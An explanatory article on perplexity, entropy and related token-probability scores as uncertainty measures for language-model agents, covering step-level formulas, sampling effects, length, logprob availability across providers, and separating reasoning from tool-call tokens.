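# Perplexity as a measure of uncertainty in language-model agents: reasoning, tool calls and retrieved text

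## Language-model agents and token probabilities

A language-model agent is a language model that runs in a loop. It writes out some reasoning, calls a tool such as a web search, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it gives an answer. Perplexity is computed from the probabilities the model assigned to the words it wrote; the higher those probabilities, the lower the perplexity. Because the model already produces these probabilities as it writes, calculating perplexity takes almost no extra computation, and researchers use it as a rough gauge of how uncertain an agent is at each point in a long task.

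### One step of a web-research agent

*ParallelMuse* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab, divides the work of a web-searching agent into steps. Each step contains a reasoning passage, a tool call and the tool's response. A trajectory is the whole sequence of steps on one task, up to the final answer.

BrowseComp is a benchmark of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. One question asks for a person who was headmaster of a school between the 1940s and the 1960s, taught a future Nobel laureate, and became an ambassador in the 1970s (the answer is Francis L. Bartels). *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu et al., 2026) includes a seven-step trajectory of an agent working on this question. The agent has a search tool, which returns Google's top ten results, and a visit tool, which fetches a page and summarizes the relevant parts. The first step looks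 roughly like this, with the real query and plausible reasoning invented for illustration.

| Part of the step | Text | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | The ambassador clue looks easiest to search, so start there. | The model writes it |
| Tool call | search: headmaster turned ambassador 1970s | The model writes it |
| Tool response | Ten results, each with a title, a snippet and an address | The search tool supplies it and the model reads it |

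The ten results are then added to the text the model already has, and the next step begins. In this trajectory, the agent later added the Nobel Prize to its queries, opened Bartels's Wikipedia page at step 5 and confirmed the answer at step 7.

The last column of the table matters for any measure based on probabilities. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the same loop as a chain of actions and observations. The model generates the actions from its probability distribution, while the observations come from outside sources such as a user, a database or a website. The probability of a search query is therefore the probability that the model would write it, but the model did not generate the search results.

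### Surprisal, entropy and perplexity

Language models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to one. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025), gives the example of a sentence that begins "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where "blue" and "clear" are likely next words and "refrigerator" is not. The software writes by drawing one token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating. Anyone with access to the model can therefore save, next to each token, the probability it had when the software drew it.

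A token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of its probability. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare writes it as log₂(1/p) and credits the definition to Claude Shannon. A token with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with probability 1/64 has 6 bits, and a certain token has zero. Logarithms are convenient because the probability of a passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and the logarithm turns that product into a sum. *ParallelMuse* uses natural logarithms and an exponential instead of bits, which changes the unit of surprisal but not the perplexity.

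Surprisal measures how improbable a particular generated token was. Entropy is the expected surprisal over the whole distribution before a token is sampled, H = −Σ p log p. Jurafsky and Martin borrow a standard example about betting on eight horses. If a bettor picks four of the horses with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and each of the other four with probability 1/64, the favorite has a surprisal of 1 bit, each of the last four has 6 bits, and the entropy is 2 bits. If the bettor picks all eight equally often, the entropy rises to 3 bits. More generally, *The Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon and Weaver, 1949) states that entropy is zero only when one outcome is certain and, for a given number of outcomes, is largest when all of them are equally likely.

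Perplexity is the exponential of the average surprisal over a stretch of text. For N tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

perplexity = exp[ −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N) ]

A toy language from Jurafsky and Martin has only three words, red, green and blue. On the text "red red red red blue", a model that gives each word a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3. A second model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. It assigns the text a probability of 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096, so its perplexity is the fifth root of 1/0.04096, or about 1.89. Although three words are possible at every position, the text is about as predictable for the second model as a choice between slightly fewer than two equally likely words.

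Perplexity is most usefully read as an effective count of equally likely choices. If the outcome of an eight-horse race has an entropy of 2 bits, its perplexity is 2² = 4, the same as for a race between four equally likely horses.

Averaging makes long and short texts comparable, since any text becomes less probable as it grows. But it can also hide a single unlikely token. If 99 tokens in a 100-token passage were certain and one had a probability of 1 in 100, the perplexity would be about 1.05, the same as if every token had a probability of about 95.5%. The perplexity would be this low even if the unlikely token were the name the whole search depended on.

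Perplexity comes from speech recognition. In the 1970s Fred Jelinek's group at IBM needed a way to measure how hard a recognition task was. In 1977 Jelinek and colleagues proposed perplexity as a better measure of "equivalent choice" than vocabulary size or simple counts of which words the grammar allowed next. They used counterexamples to show that both of those were inadequate, and conceded that perplexity had weaknesses too. One IBM task had a vocabulary of 1,000 words and a perplexity of 21.11 per word. A Carnegie Mellon task had 1,011 words but a perplexity of only 6.41, lower than the 7.74 of another IBM task with 250 words. Perplexity also had some connection to recognition errors. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes a linear relationship between the entropy of the language models in a set of recognition tests and the log-odds of the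 word error rate.

Perplexity later became the standard measure for evaluating language models. Jurafsky and Martin trained three simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on another 1.5 million words from the newspaper. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the one that used the previous word 170, and the one that used the previous two words 109. Lower perplexity is better here because the model is predicting text that journalists wrote. Jurafsky and Martin warn, however, that lower perplexity does not guarantee better performance on a real task.

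In language-model agents, perplexity is measured on text the model generated itself, so its probabilities are not tested against what another writer or speaker said. For a long text sampled from a model's own distribution, the average surprisal is close to the average entropy, a result that goes back to Shannon, and *Last Step Matters* writes perplexity as the exponential of entropy. The two can differ considerably over a ten-token search query. A low perplexity on an agent's own words therefore means that the model had few likely options for most tokens, not that it predicted anything in the world accurately.

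### Ranking failures and giving correct probabilities

An uncertainty score for each run of an agent can have two desirable properties, and it can have either without the other.

One test of an uncertainty score is whether it ranks failed runs above successful ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Hanley and McNeil's *The meaning and use of the area under a receiver operating characteristic* (1982) explains it for medical imaging as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one. For agents, it is the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything below 0.5 means that successful runs tend to get the higher uncertainty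 scores.

Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, give the usual definition of calibration: among all predictions made with confidence p, a fraction p should turn out correct. If an agent puts its chance of success at 70% on each of a hundred runs, about seventy should succeed.

Suppose five of ten runs succeed. One score assigns a 95% chance of success to each run that succeeds and 90% to each run that fails. It ranks the runs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but it is badly calibrated because the runs rated at 90% never succeed. The average gap between its confidence and the actual success rate is 47.5 percentage points. A second score assigns 50% to all ten runs. It is perfectly calibrated because half of them succeed, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't distinguish between runs.

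The split also appears outside toy cases. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how models use uncertainty, cites work by Taubenfeld and colleagues on choosing among several lines of reasoning. They found that methods with good calibration across many questions often had difficulty separating right from wrong reasoning on a single question.

Ranking is a more natural test for perplexity than calibration. A perplexity of 1.3 is not a probability, so someone must convert it into a chance of success before checking its calibration, for instance by fitting a curve to past runs. AUROC uses only the order of the scores, so a good AUROC cannot justify a rule like "stop when the chance of failure passes 80%". AUROC can also overstate how well a score predicts correctness. Lin and colleagues point out that longer outputs accumulate more total surprisal,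 so a score that tracks length can look predictive just because length and correctness are correlated. Dividing by length, as perplexity does, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

### Why anyone wants a score for every step

The simplest reason is that every further step costs money for model computation and tool use, and trajectories are long. In the *Last Step Matters* experiments, which allowed up to 80 tool calls, agents averaged 31.6 steps on BrowseComp, 20.7 on its Chinese counterpart and 13.5 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Only 32.0% of the BrowseComp runs ended in a correct answer. An operator who could identify the unsuccessful runs by step 10 would save a lot of searching.

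Mistakes also carry forward, because everything an agent writes depends on the text it already has. An agent that misreads a date in step 2 may spend the next twenty steps looking for the wrong person, and by the time a doubtful final answer appears, it can be very hard to find where things went wrong. Some actions do more harm than a wasted search. Oh and colleagues give the example of a flight-booking agent that has to decide whether to finalize a reservation or ask another question about dates and budget. A warning is much more useful before the purchase, when there is still time to ask the user, check a source or start again from an earlier point.

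Even perfectly calibrated estimates of each step's chance of success don't determine the chance that the whole run succeeds, so multiplying them can give the wrong answer. Lin and colleagues give an example in which an agent takes two steps, both of which must succeed, and a single fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads, an estimate of 50% is perfectly calibrated for each. The product is 25%, but the run succeeds half the time. If step 1 instead succeeds on heads and step 2 on tails, the estimates are still perfectly calibrated and the product is still 25%, but the run can never succeed. Real agents can also retry a failed search, so a failed step doesn't always make the run fail.

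Token probabilities are an attractive source of such scores mainly because the alternatives have drawbacks. Running the agent many times to see whether the answers agree multiplies the computation and, if the comparison uses final answers, only works once the runs have finished. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number takes little computation, but Oh and colleagues note that the practice lacks theoretical grounding. The model already computes token probabilities as it generates text, and they have a long-standing theory behind them. Their main practical drawback is that many providers of closed models do not consistently release them, which is why *Last Step Matters* tests only models with downloadable weights.

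*ParallelMuse* uses the perplexity of each step as a proxy for the agent's "self-uncertainty". This is a more ambitious use than that of Jelinek's group, which wanted to measure how hard a stretch of speech was to predict. An operator deciding whether to let an agent continue wants to know whether it has found the right person or page and whether its next move is right. The question is whether the probability of an agent's words shows how sure the agent is about these things.

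## The perplexity of one step

Li and colleagues' *ParallelMuse* computes two perplexities for each step an agent takes, one for the reasoning and one for the tool call. Reasoning tokens are the ones the model writes while thinking, before it makes a tool call or gives an answer. Tool-call tokens, which the paper calls "exploration tokens", name a tool and fill in its arguments. Markers in the model's output separate the two kinds of token. The paper doesn't compute a perplexity for the tool's response, because the model doesn't write it.

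### The formula

For the tokens of kind f in step t, the formula is:

PPL(f, t) = exp[ −(1/|Tₜᶠ|) × Σ log p(xₜᵢ | all text before xₜᵢ) ]

Here f is either r, for reasoning, or e, for exploration. Tₜᶠ is the set of tokens of that kind in step t, and |Tₜᶠ| is its size. The i-th token of the step is xₜᵢ, and p is the probability the model gave it. The sum covers only the tokens in Tₜᶠ, so this is ordinary perplexity restricted to one kind of token in one step.

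Suppose a tool call consists of the query "headmaster turned ambassador 1970s", with one token per word and these invented probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Surprisal in nats | 1 / probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| headmaster | 0.5 | 0.693 | 2 |
| turned | 0.25 | 1.386 | 4 |
| ambassador | 0.8 | 0.223 | 1.25 |
| 1970s | 0.4 | 0.916 | 2.5 |

The average surprisal is 0.805 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and its exponential, the perplexity, is 2.24. Multiplying the four probabilities gives 0.04, and the fourth root of 1/0.04 is also 2.24. The query was about as predictable as four choices, each among slightly more than two equally likely tokens.

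*ParallelMuse* describes the measure in prose as "the average PPL of tokens", but its formula takes the geometric mean of the token perplexities. Read literally, the prose describes their ordinary average. The perplexity of a single token is 1 divided by its probability, so the ordinary average of the last column would be 9.75/4, or 2.44. The geometric mean is never larger than the ordinary average.

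The gap is small here but can be much larger. For three tokens with a probability of 0.9 each and one with a probability of 0.001, the formula gives 6.09 and the ordinary average gives 251. The formula matches the standard definition, so it is the better choice for reproducing the measure.

The printed formula is also easy to misread. Its sum runs up to the number of all tokens in the step, but a side condition restricts it to tokens of kind f. Suppose a step has 200 reasoning tokens and 10 tool-call tokens, all with a surprisal of 0.3 nats. The tool-call perplexity should be about 1.35. A program that omits the condition would add up all 210 surprisals, divide by 10 and get a perplexity of about 545.

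### The text before each token

Each token's probability depends on all the text before it, including the question, the reasoning and tool calls of earlier steps, and everything the tools have returned. Retrieved tokens therefore affect every later term of the sum, although the sum has no terms for the retrieved tokens themselves.

In the Bartels trajectory from *Last Step Matters*, the agent searched at step 6 for Nobel Prize winners among the alumni of Mfantsipim School, which the original question doesn't name. The model would probably have given "Mfantsipim" a very low probability at step 1, and a much higher one after opening the Wikipedia page of the school's former headmaster. The drop in surprisal would partly reflect real progress and partly the ease with which a model repeats a word it has just read.

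Tool-call tokens also come after the reasoning in the same step. If the reasoning ends with a plan to search for a particular phrase, the query is easy to predict, even if the plan was doubtful. A low tool-call perplexity may simply mean that the wording was already in the reasoning.

Farzaneh and Simeone (2026), in *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat*, studied agents that use a small model on a local device and pass a decision to a larger model in the cloud when the perplexity of an action is too high. They found that long reasoning could make the small model overconfident in a poor action, so that its perplexity fell below the threshold and the decision was not passed on. Their method monitors the small model's internal activations, stops the reasoning once the intended action has settled, and measures perplexity at that point.

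On a simulated household-robot task, this system used 64% fewer reasoning tokens than one that reasoned to the end before deciding whether to defer, and it earned a higher reward. Farzaneh and Simeone interpret the higher reward as further evidence of overconfidence. But the two systems also chose their thresholds by different procedures, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stopping early. Still, the perplexity of a tool call depends on when the reasoning stopped as well as on the action.

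### Other scores from the same probabilities

Perplexity is one of several scores that researchers compute from token probabilities. In the table below, sᵢ is the surprisal of token i, Hᵢ is the entropy of the model's distribution at that position, and n is the number of tokens.

| Score | Formula | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | exp[(1/n) Σ sᵢ] | A single unlikely token among many likely ones |
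| Log-perplexity | (1/n) Σ sᵢ | The same |
| Sequence probability, as a negative logarithm | Σ sᵢ | Whether the tokens were unlikely or just numerous |
| Mean token entropy | (1/n) Σ Hᵢ | Whether the model wrote a likely or an unlikely token |
| Maximum surprisal | the largest sᵢ | Every token but one |
| Maximum token entropy | the largest Hᵢ | Every position but one, and which token the model wrote there |

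Log-perplexity and perplexity rank individual steps in the same order, but their averages over steps can rank runs differently. For example, a run with step perplexities of 1 and 9 has a higher average perplexity than a run with 4 and 4, but a lower average log-perplexity.

The label "PPL" can be confusing because it sometimes means log-perplexity. Farzaneh and Simeone use it this way, following earlier work, and they say so. Their candidate thresholds for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require two supporting passages, run from 0.258 to 0.392 nats, or ordinary perplexities of 1.29 to 1.48. For a set of basic Python problems, where the action is a whole function, the thresholds correspond to perplexities of only 1.09 to 1.15. A perplexity of 1.2 would be above every threshold for the programming task but below every threshold for the questions, so no single value counts as "uncertain"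 across tasks.

Entropy can show how probability is spread over the tokens the model didn't write, which surprisal doesn't measure. Suppose the model writes a token with a probability of 0.6. Its surprisal is 0.51 nats however the remaining 0.4 is distributed. The entropy is 0.67 nats if one other token has all of the remaining probability, and 2.15 nats if forty tokens have 0.01 each. But entropy doesn't show whether the model wrote the most likely token or one of the forty others.

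Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in their paper on the agent-training method *T²PO*, object that entropy also has an awkward scale. Entropy is zero when a model is certain of one token and 0.69 nats when it is evenly split between two. They consider this difference negligible because the maximum is about 11.9 nats with a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. But that maximum is a poor standard of comparison for the text models write. Correa and de Matos (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Loop*, examined 50,000 generated tokens and found entropies clustering around 0.2 and 1.3 nats, which makes a difference of 0.69 nats large by comparison.

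*T²PO* adds a score, the average surprisal of the j most likely tokens at each position. Wang and colleagues call it confidence because it rises as the model becomes more certain. If the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.98 and 0.01, the score is 2.31, and if they have 0.5 each, it is 0.69. The score ignores how the model divides the remaining probability among other tokens, so they combine it with entropy.

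The maximum scores keep averaging from hiding uncertainty about a crucial token, but they don't distinguish crucial tokens from trivial ones. A model that is unsure whether to write "film" or "movie" may produce a higher maximum than one that is slightly unsure about a date.

Correa and de Matos have a model rewrite its answer if perplexity exceeds 1.4, if any token's entropy exceeds 1.5 nats, or if at least three tokens have probabilities below 0.5. Perplexity alone triggered 45% of the rewrites, maximum entropy alone triggered 30%, and the count of improbable tokens alone triggered 15%. In the remaining 10%, more than one score passed its threshold.

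Removing the entropy check and relying on perplexity alone cut the share of answers the model rewrote from 31.2% to 18.4%. Quality as rated by humans fell from 94.7% to 87.3% of a stronger reasoning model's. Entropy and perplexity clearly flag different answers. The drop in quality is weaker evidence that entropy picks out the answers that need rewriting, since the model also had fewer chances to improve its work. The test also used answers to single questions, not steps of an agent.

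### Sampling settings

Correa and de Matos give the example of a model filling the gap in "AGI is ... by 2030", where AGI stands for artificial general intelligence. The candidate words and their probabilities are "likely" (28%), "unlikely" (25%), "possible" (20%), "uncertain" (15%) and "improbable" (12%). The entropy is 1.56 nats whichever word the model writes, while the surprisal depends on the word and is 1.27 nats for "likely" and 2.12 nats for "improbable". Over many draws from these probabilities, the average surprisal approaches the entropy.

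In practice, software often draws tokens from altered probabilities. If it draws from a distribution q and then scores the tokens with a distribution p, the expected surprisal is:

expected surprisal = −Σ q log p

This equals the entropy of p when q and p are the same, and otherwise only by coincidence. Four common settings make them differ:

- Temperature raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. A temperature below 1 favors tokens that were already likely.
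- Top-p truncation keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen level, and discards the rest.
- Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token.
- Format-constrained decoding rules out any token that would break a required format, such as the syntax of a tool call.

The table shows how each affects the AGI example. The result also depends on whether the software saves the model's original probabilities or the altered ones.

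| How the software picks the word | Expected surprisal, original probabilities | Expected surprisal, altered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 1.49 | 1.45 |
| Top-p of 0.8, which excludes "improbable" | 1.49 | 1.36 |
| Greedy decoding | 1.27 | 0 |
| A format that allows only "uncertain" | 1.90 | 0 |

Under greedy decoding, perplexity computed from the probabilities as altered by decoding is 1 for every passage, which makes it useless. Perplexity computed from the model's original probabilities is still informative, but it can never exceed the exponential of the average entropy. A required format can raise or lower surprisal. If the model gave a low probability to a token that the format requires, that token has a high surprisal under the original probabilities, even though no other token was allowed.

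*T²PO*, by Wang and colleagues, gives an example of this in an agent. To stop the model from overthinking, the software sets the probability of the end-of-reasoning marker to 1 and the probability of every other token to 0. It then inserts a line break and the marker that opens an action. Because the software forces these tokens, their probabilities can't be used to infer what the model would have done.

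*Last Step Matters* runs its agents at a temperature of 1 with a top-p of 0.95. This is close to sampling from the model's own distribution, but cutting off the last 5% can make the surprisal of the written token much lower than the entropy. For example, if one token has a probability of 0.95 and 500 others have 0.0001 each, the entropy is 0.51 nats. With a top-p of 0.95, the agent always writes the leading token, whose surprisal is 0.05 nats.

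Perplexity and entropy nevertheless gave similar results in those experiments. *Last Step Matters* tested how well scores from the final step separate failed runs from successful ones, in 15 combinations of model and benchmark. In 12 of them, the AUROCs of perplexity and average entropy differed by less than 0.02. The AUROCs of maximum surprisal and maximum token entropy were that close in only four. This is roughly what the mathematics would suggest, because random variation between individual draws tends to average out over a long passage, whereas a maximum depends on a single token.

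### Length

Dividing by length keeps long passages from looking uncertain just because they are long, but it also gives a single unlikely token much more weight in a short passage. Suppose one token has a probability of 1 in 100 and every other token has a probability of 1. The perplexity is 2.51 for a five-token search query and 1.01 for a 500-token reasoning passage. This difference comes only from length, so it doesn't show that the agent was less sure of its query than of its reasoning.

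Averages over short passages are also noisier. If token surprisals were independent with a standard deviation of 1 nat, their average would have a standard deviation of 0.32 nats over 10 tokens and 0.03 nats over 1,000. The surprisals of real tokens aren't independent, but averages over short passages still tend to vary more.

This matters for *ParallelMuse*, which looks for the steps with the highest perplexity. It ranks steps by one kind of token at a time, so it doesn't compare short queries with long reasoning. But queries also vary in length, and a very short one is more likely to reach the top of the ranking by chance.

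Predictable padding, by contrast, lowers perplexity. A tool call usually contains brackets, quotation marks and field names that are easy for the model to predict. If the four-token query from the earlier example came with six such tokens, each with a probability of 1, its perplexity would fall from 2.24 to 1.38, although the agent would be no surer of its search. The same query can therefore have different perplexities in two tools with different formats, or in two programs if only one counts the brackets.

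Maximum scores are immune to padding but not to length. A longer passage simply has more chances to include a very unlikely token.

### Access to log-probabilities

All of these scores require the log probabilities of tokens (logprobs). Perplexity requires only the logprob of each token the model wrote, while entropy requires the whole distribution, or at least a large part of it.

The leading closed models mostly don't provide logprobs. In November 2026, OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6* listed them as unsupported whenever a model's reasoning is on. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't run with reasoning off, so developers get no logprobs from them. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna can, but then they produce no separate reasoning to score. A developer could ask one of these three to reason in its ordinary output, but that would be a different kind of agent.

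OpenAI's reference for its chat interface describes logprobs for the tokens in a message's content, but tool calls are in a separate field, so their logprobs may not be available. The interface also returns −9999.0 in place of a token's log-probability if the token isn't among the 20 most likely. Including one such value in the average for a 100-token passage would raise the perplexity to more than 10⁴³.

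In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, developers reported getting logprobs from the earlier models GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. In one developer's tests, asking GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4 for two or more alternatives at each position produced server errors, so the logprobs available from those two models were enough to calculate perplexity but not entropy.

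Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's models run on Claude. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for logprobs and always leaves that field of the response empty. It doesn't return Claude's reasoning either. Anthropic's native interface can return a summary of the reasoning, but the summary can't be used to measure the reasoning's perplexity, because its tokens aren't the ones the model reasoned with.

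*Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) announced in July 2025 that Gemini on Google's Vertex AI platform could return logprobs for each chosen token and its top alternatives. Users later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for logprobs from preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had suddenly stopped working. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug. The reply said it was intended and that logprobs "are no longer returned for 3.X models".

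DeepSeek is a partial exception, because its interface has included a field for the logprobs of message content. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* describes the reasoning as a field separate from that content, and states that temperature and top-p settings have no effect while the model is thinking. Researchers can avoid such limits by downloading the company's models and running them on their own machines.

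Partial access also distorts entropy. Correa and de Matos used GPT-4.1 mini through OpenAI's interface, which returns probabilities for only the most likely tokens, so they rescaled those probabilities to add up to one. This works well when a few tokens have nearly all the probability. But in the example with one token at 0.95 and 500 at 0.0001, rescaling the top 20 tokens would give an entropy of 0.02 nats instead of 0.51.

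Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, avoid all of these problems. A researcher can save the full distribution for every reasoning and tool-call token, choose the sampling settings, and know whether the saved probabilities are original or altered. They can also feed a finished trajectory back through the model and score it again.

*ParallelMuse* tests four open-weight models: two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus and Alibaba's own Tongyi-DeepResearch. Farzaneh and Simeone use small versions of DeepSeek-R1, and their method needs the model's internal activations as well as its probabilities. The evidence on step perplexity therefore comes mostly from open-weight models, and outside researchers can't check whether the findings also hold for GPT-6 Astra.

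## Separating reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens

Computing separate perplexities for reasoning and tool calls requires deciding which tokens belong to which. *ParallelMuse* (Li et al.) uses the special tokens that reasoning models generate at the start and end of a passage of thinking and around a tool call, which make the two fairly easy to separate.

The harness, which is the program that runs the agent's loop and passes its calls to the tools, can also separate reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens. OpenHands, an open-source harness for coding agents, keeps the free text of each message separate from the structured tool call. *How to Speculate about Uncertainty in Agentic Coding?* (Grotov and Malykh, 2026) counts the free text as reasoning and the function's name and arguments as the action. For a simple step, with one thought followed by one search query, markers and message structure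 give the same result.

*ParallelMuse* separates reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens because the two have different patterns of uncertainty. In its preliminary experiments, branching without this separation brought no observable gain. Other papers score different parts of the agent's output, so the "uncertainty of a step" can refer to different text in each. Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, score only the agent's actions and leave reasoning tokens to future work. *Rethinking the Role of Entropy in Optimizing Tool-Use Behaviors* (2026) measures entropy over reasoning alone and compares the passage before a tool call with the passage after it. Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, put thinking, planning and tool calls into a single stream of log-probabilities. In *Last Step Matters*, Li and colleagues compute one perplexity per step.

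### Tokens that are hard to classify

After closing its thinking passage, a model may write "I'll check the ambassador's biography next" before calling a tool. That sentence is a plan outside the thinking markers. It counts as reasoning under the OpenHands rule, but a rule limited to marked thinking would exclude it. *ParallelMuse*'s two sets together contain every token the model writes in a step, so the sentence must go into one of them.

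Another option is to use more than two categories. *TimeWarp* (2026), a paper on web agents, divides each response into action, chain-of-thought, planning and memory tokens. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) uses three categories: thinking, ordinary messages and tool calls.

Code is harder, because the same passage can be both reasoning and action. The agents that Zhang and colleagues studied in *Agentic Confidence Calibration* call their tools by writing Python. Such an agent might begin the headmaster question like this (an invented example):

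```
# The ambassador clue looks easiest, so start there.
results = search("headmaster turned ambassador 1970s")
for r in results[:3]:
    print(visit(r))
```

The comment is reasoning and the text in quotation marks is a search query. The "3" is a decision about how many pages to read. If the whole block counts as a tool call, its perplexity includes the comment. A program could strip out comments, but a model can also reason in the code itself, for instance by computing a date to check a guess. When a coding agent edits a file, the arguments of the call may contain the entire bug fix, including much of the important reasoning.

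The last step of a run usually gives a final answer and has no tool call, so its set of tool-call tokens is empty and the *ParallelMuse* formula would divide by zero. Bouchard and Chauhan avoid this by counting a message to the user as an action. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on tree search, treats reasoning segments, tool calls and final answers all as actions. Either choice gives the last step a score, but that score is computed over a paragraph of prose and is hard to compare with the perplexity of a five-word query.

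Some models call tools without first writing a passage between thinking markers. DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, one of the four models in *ParallelMuse*, calls tools outside its thinking mode. The paper still reports results for branching on that model's reasoning, which is presumably the ordinary text before the call. If so, "reasoning perplexity" doesn't measure quite the same thing for this model as for one with a separate thinking passage.

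The proportions of reasoning and tool-call tokens also depend on the model and its mode. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* reports that thinking made up 45.8% to 67.6% of the output of a thinking version of Google's Gemma, depending on the workload, and 29.0% to 40.7% for a thinking version of Alibaba's Qwen. The non-thinking versions produced no thinking tokens, and tool calls made up 87.8% to 98.2% of the non-thinking Gemma's output.

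Perplexity pooled over reasoning and tool-call tokens depends on the share of each. Suppose two agents both have a perplexity of 1.5 on reasoning and 1.1 on tool calls. If reasoning makes up 60% of one agent's tokens and 30% of the other's, their pooled perplexities are 1.32 and 1.21. The first agent looks less certain only because more of its tokens are reasoning.

### How predictable tokens hide uncertain ones

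Suppose an agent writes four reasoning tokens with a perplexity of 2.24, then makes a tool call. The call has ten formatting tokens, each with a probability of 0.99, and a two-token query whose tokens have probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2.

| Tokens scored | Number of tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| The query | 2 | 7.07 |
| The whole tool call | 12 | 1.40 |
| The tool call and the reasoning | 16 | 1.57 |

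The ten formatting tokens have a total surprisal of 0.10 nats, compared with 3.91 nats for the query, but they make up most of the tokens in the average.

Real reasoning passages are much longer than four tokens, which makes pooling worse. With 200 reasoning tokens at a perplexity of 1.3, the pooled perplexity of the step is 1.31. If the agent had given both query tokens a probability of 0.9, the perplexity of the query would be 1.11 instead of 7.07, but the pooled figure would only drop to 1.28. Separating reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens solves this part of the problem, but not the part caused by formatting inside the call.

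Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, measured how predictable real tool calls are. They tested eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters on single requests that required calls in a fixed format. The average token had a probability of 0.97 in these calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to Natural Questions, a set of questions in everyday language.

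In one of their examples, a model had to look up the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss* and wrongly added "year=1882", an argument that the function doesn't accept. Almost every token in the response had a probability close to 1, with fewer than five noticeably lower. These included the tokens involved in the mistake, but also one where the model was merely unsure which kind of quotation mark to use.

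Ye and colleagues then wrote rules that keep only the tokens that can make a call right or wrong. These include function and parameter names, parameter values, and the punctuation that determines how many calls and arguments there are. The rules also keep the opening bracket, because a model that declined to call any function would have written something else there. The token that opens a tool call therefore records the decision to make the call, though it is easy to mistake for formatting when splitting by markers. The rules discard equals signs and the later pieces of a function's name, which follow automatically from the first piece. For one model, the rules kept 54% of the tokens.

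Discarding the remaining tokens barely improved the ranking of right and wrong calls. On the combined set of tasks, the AUROC of the summed surprisal rose from 0.76 to 0.78, and a test across models showed no systematic advantage. The average surprisal ranked calls about as well as before. The calibration error of the sum fell from 0.147 to 0.091, but that of the average hardly changed.

One plausible explanation is that formatting shifts the scores of most calls by a similar amount, which changes their level but not their order. All the calls from a given model in this test shared one format, so dilution could matter more for an agent whose tools have different formats.

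Reasoning also contains many predictable tokens. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that 50.64% of the tokens in written-out reasoning had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had an entropy above 0.672. The high-entropy tokens tended to connect one part of an argument to the next, where the reasoning could have gone another way, while the low-entropy tokens mostly finished a word or a sentence. No marker separates the two groups, so the perplexity of a reasoning passage averages a few uncertain choices with many nearly certain tokens.

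### Predicting errors in coding agents

Grotov and Malykh directly tested separating reasoning tokens from tool-call tokens. They wanted to predict whether a coding agent's next tool call would produce an error, before the harness ran it. In their method, Speculative Uncertainty, a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, reads what the agent has written and assigns a probability to each token, as if it were writing the text itself. The method uses these probabilities instead of the agent's own. It is named after speculative decoding, which speeds up language models by having a small model draft tokens and a large one check them, though here the small model checks the agent's tokens.

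The case for separating the tokens comes from 500 trajectories, half successful and half failed, of Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight coding model, working on real software issues in OpenHands. Grotov and Malykh rescaled every step so that the reasoning took up the first half and the tool call the second, then plotted the small model's average entropy along the step. Entropy was high during the reasoning and dropped sharply where the tool call began. Failing steps had higher entropy than successful ones in the reasoning, but lower entropy in the tool call.

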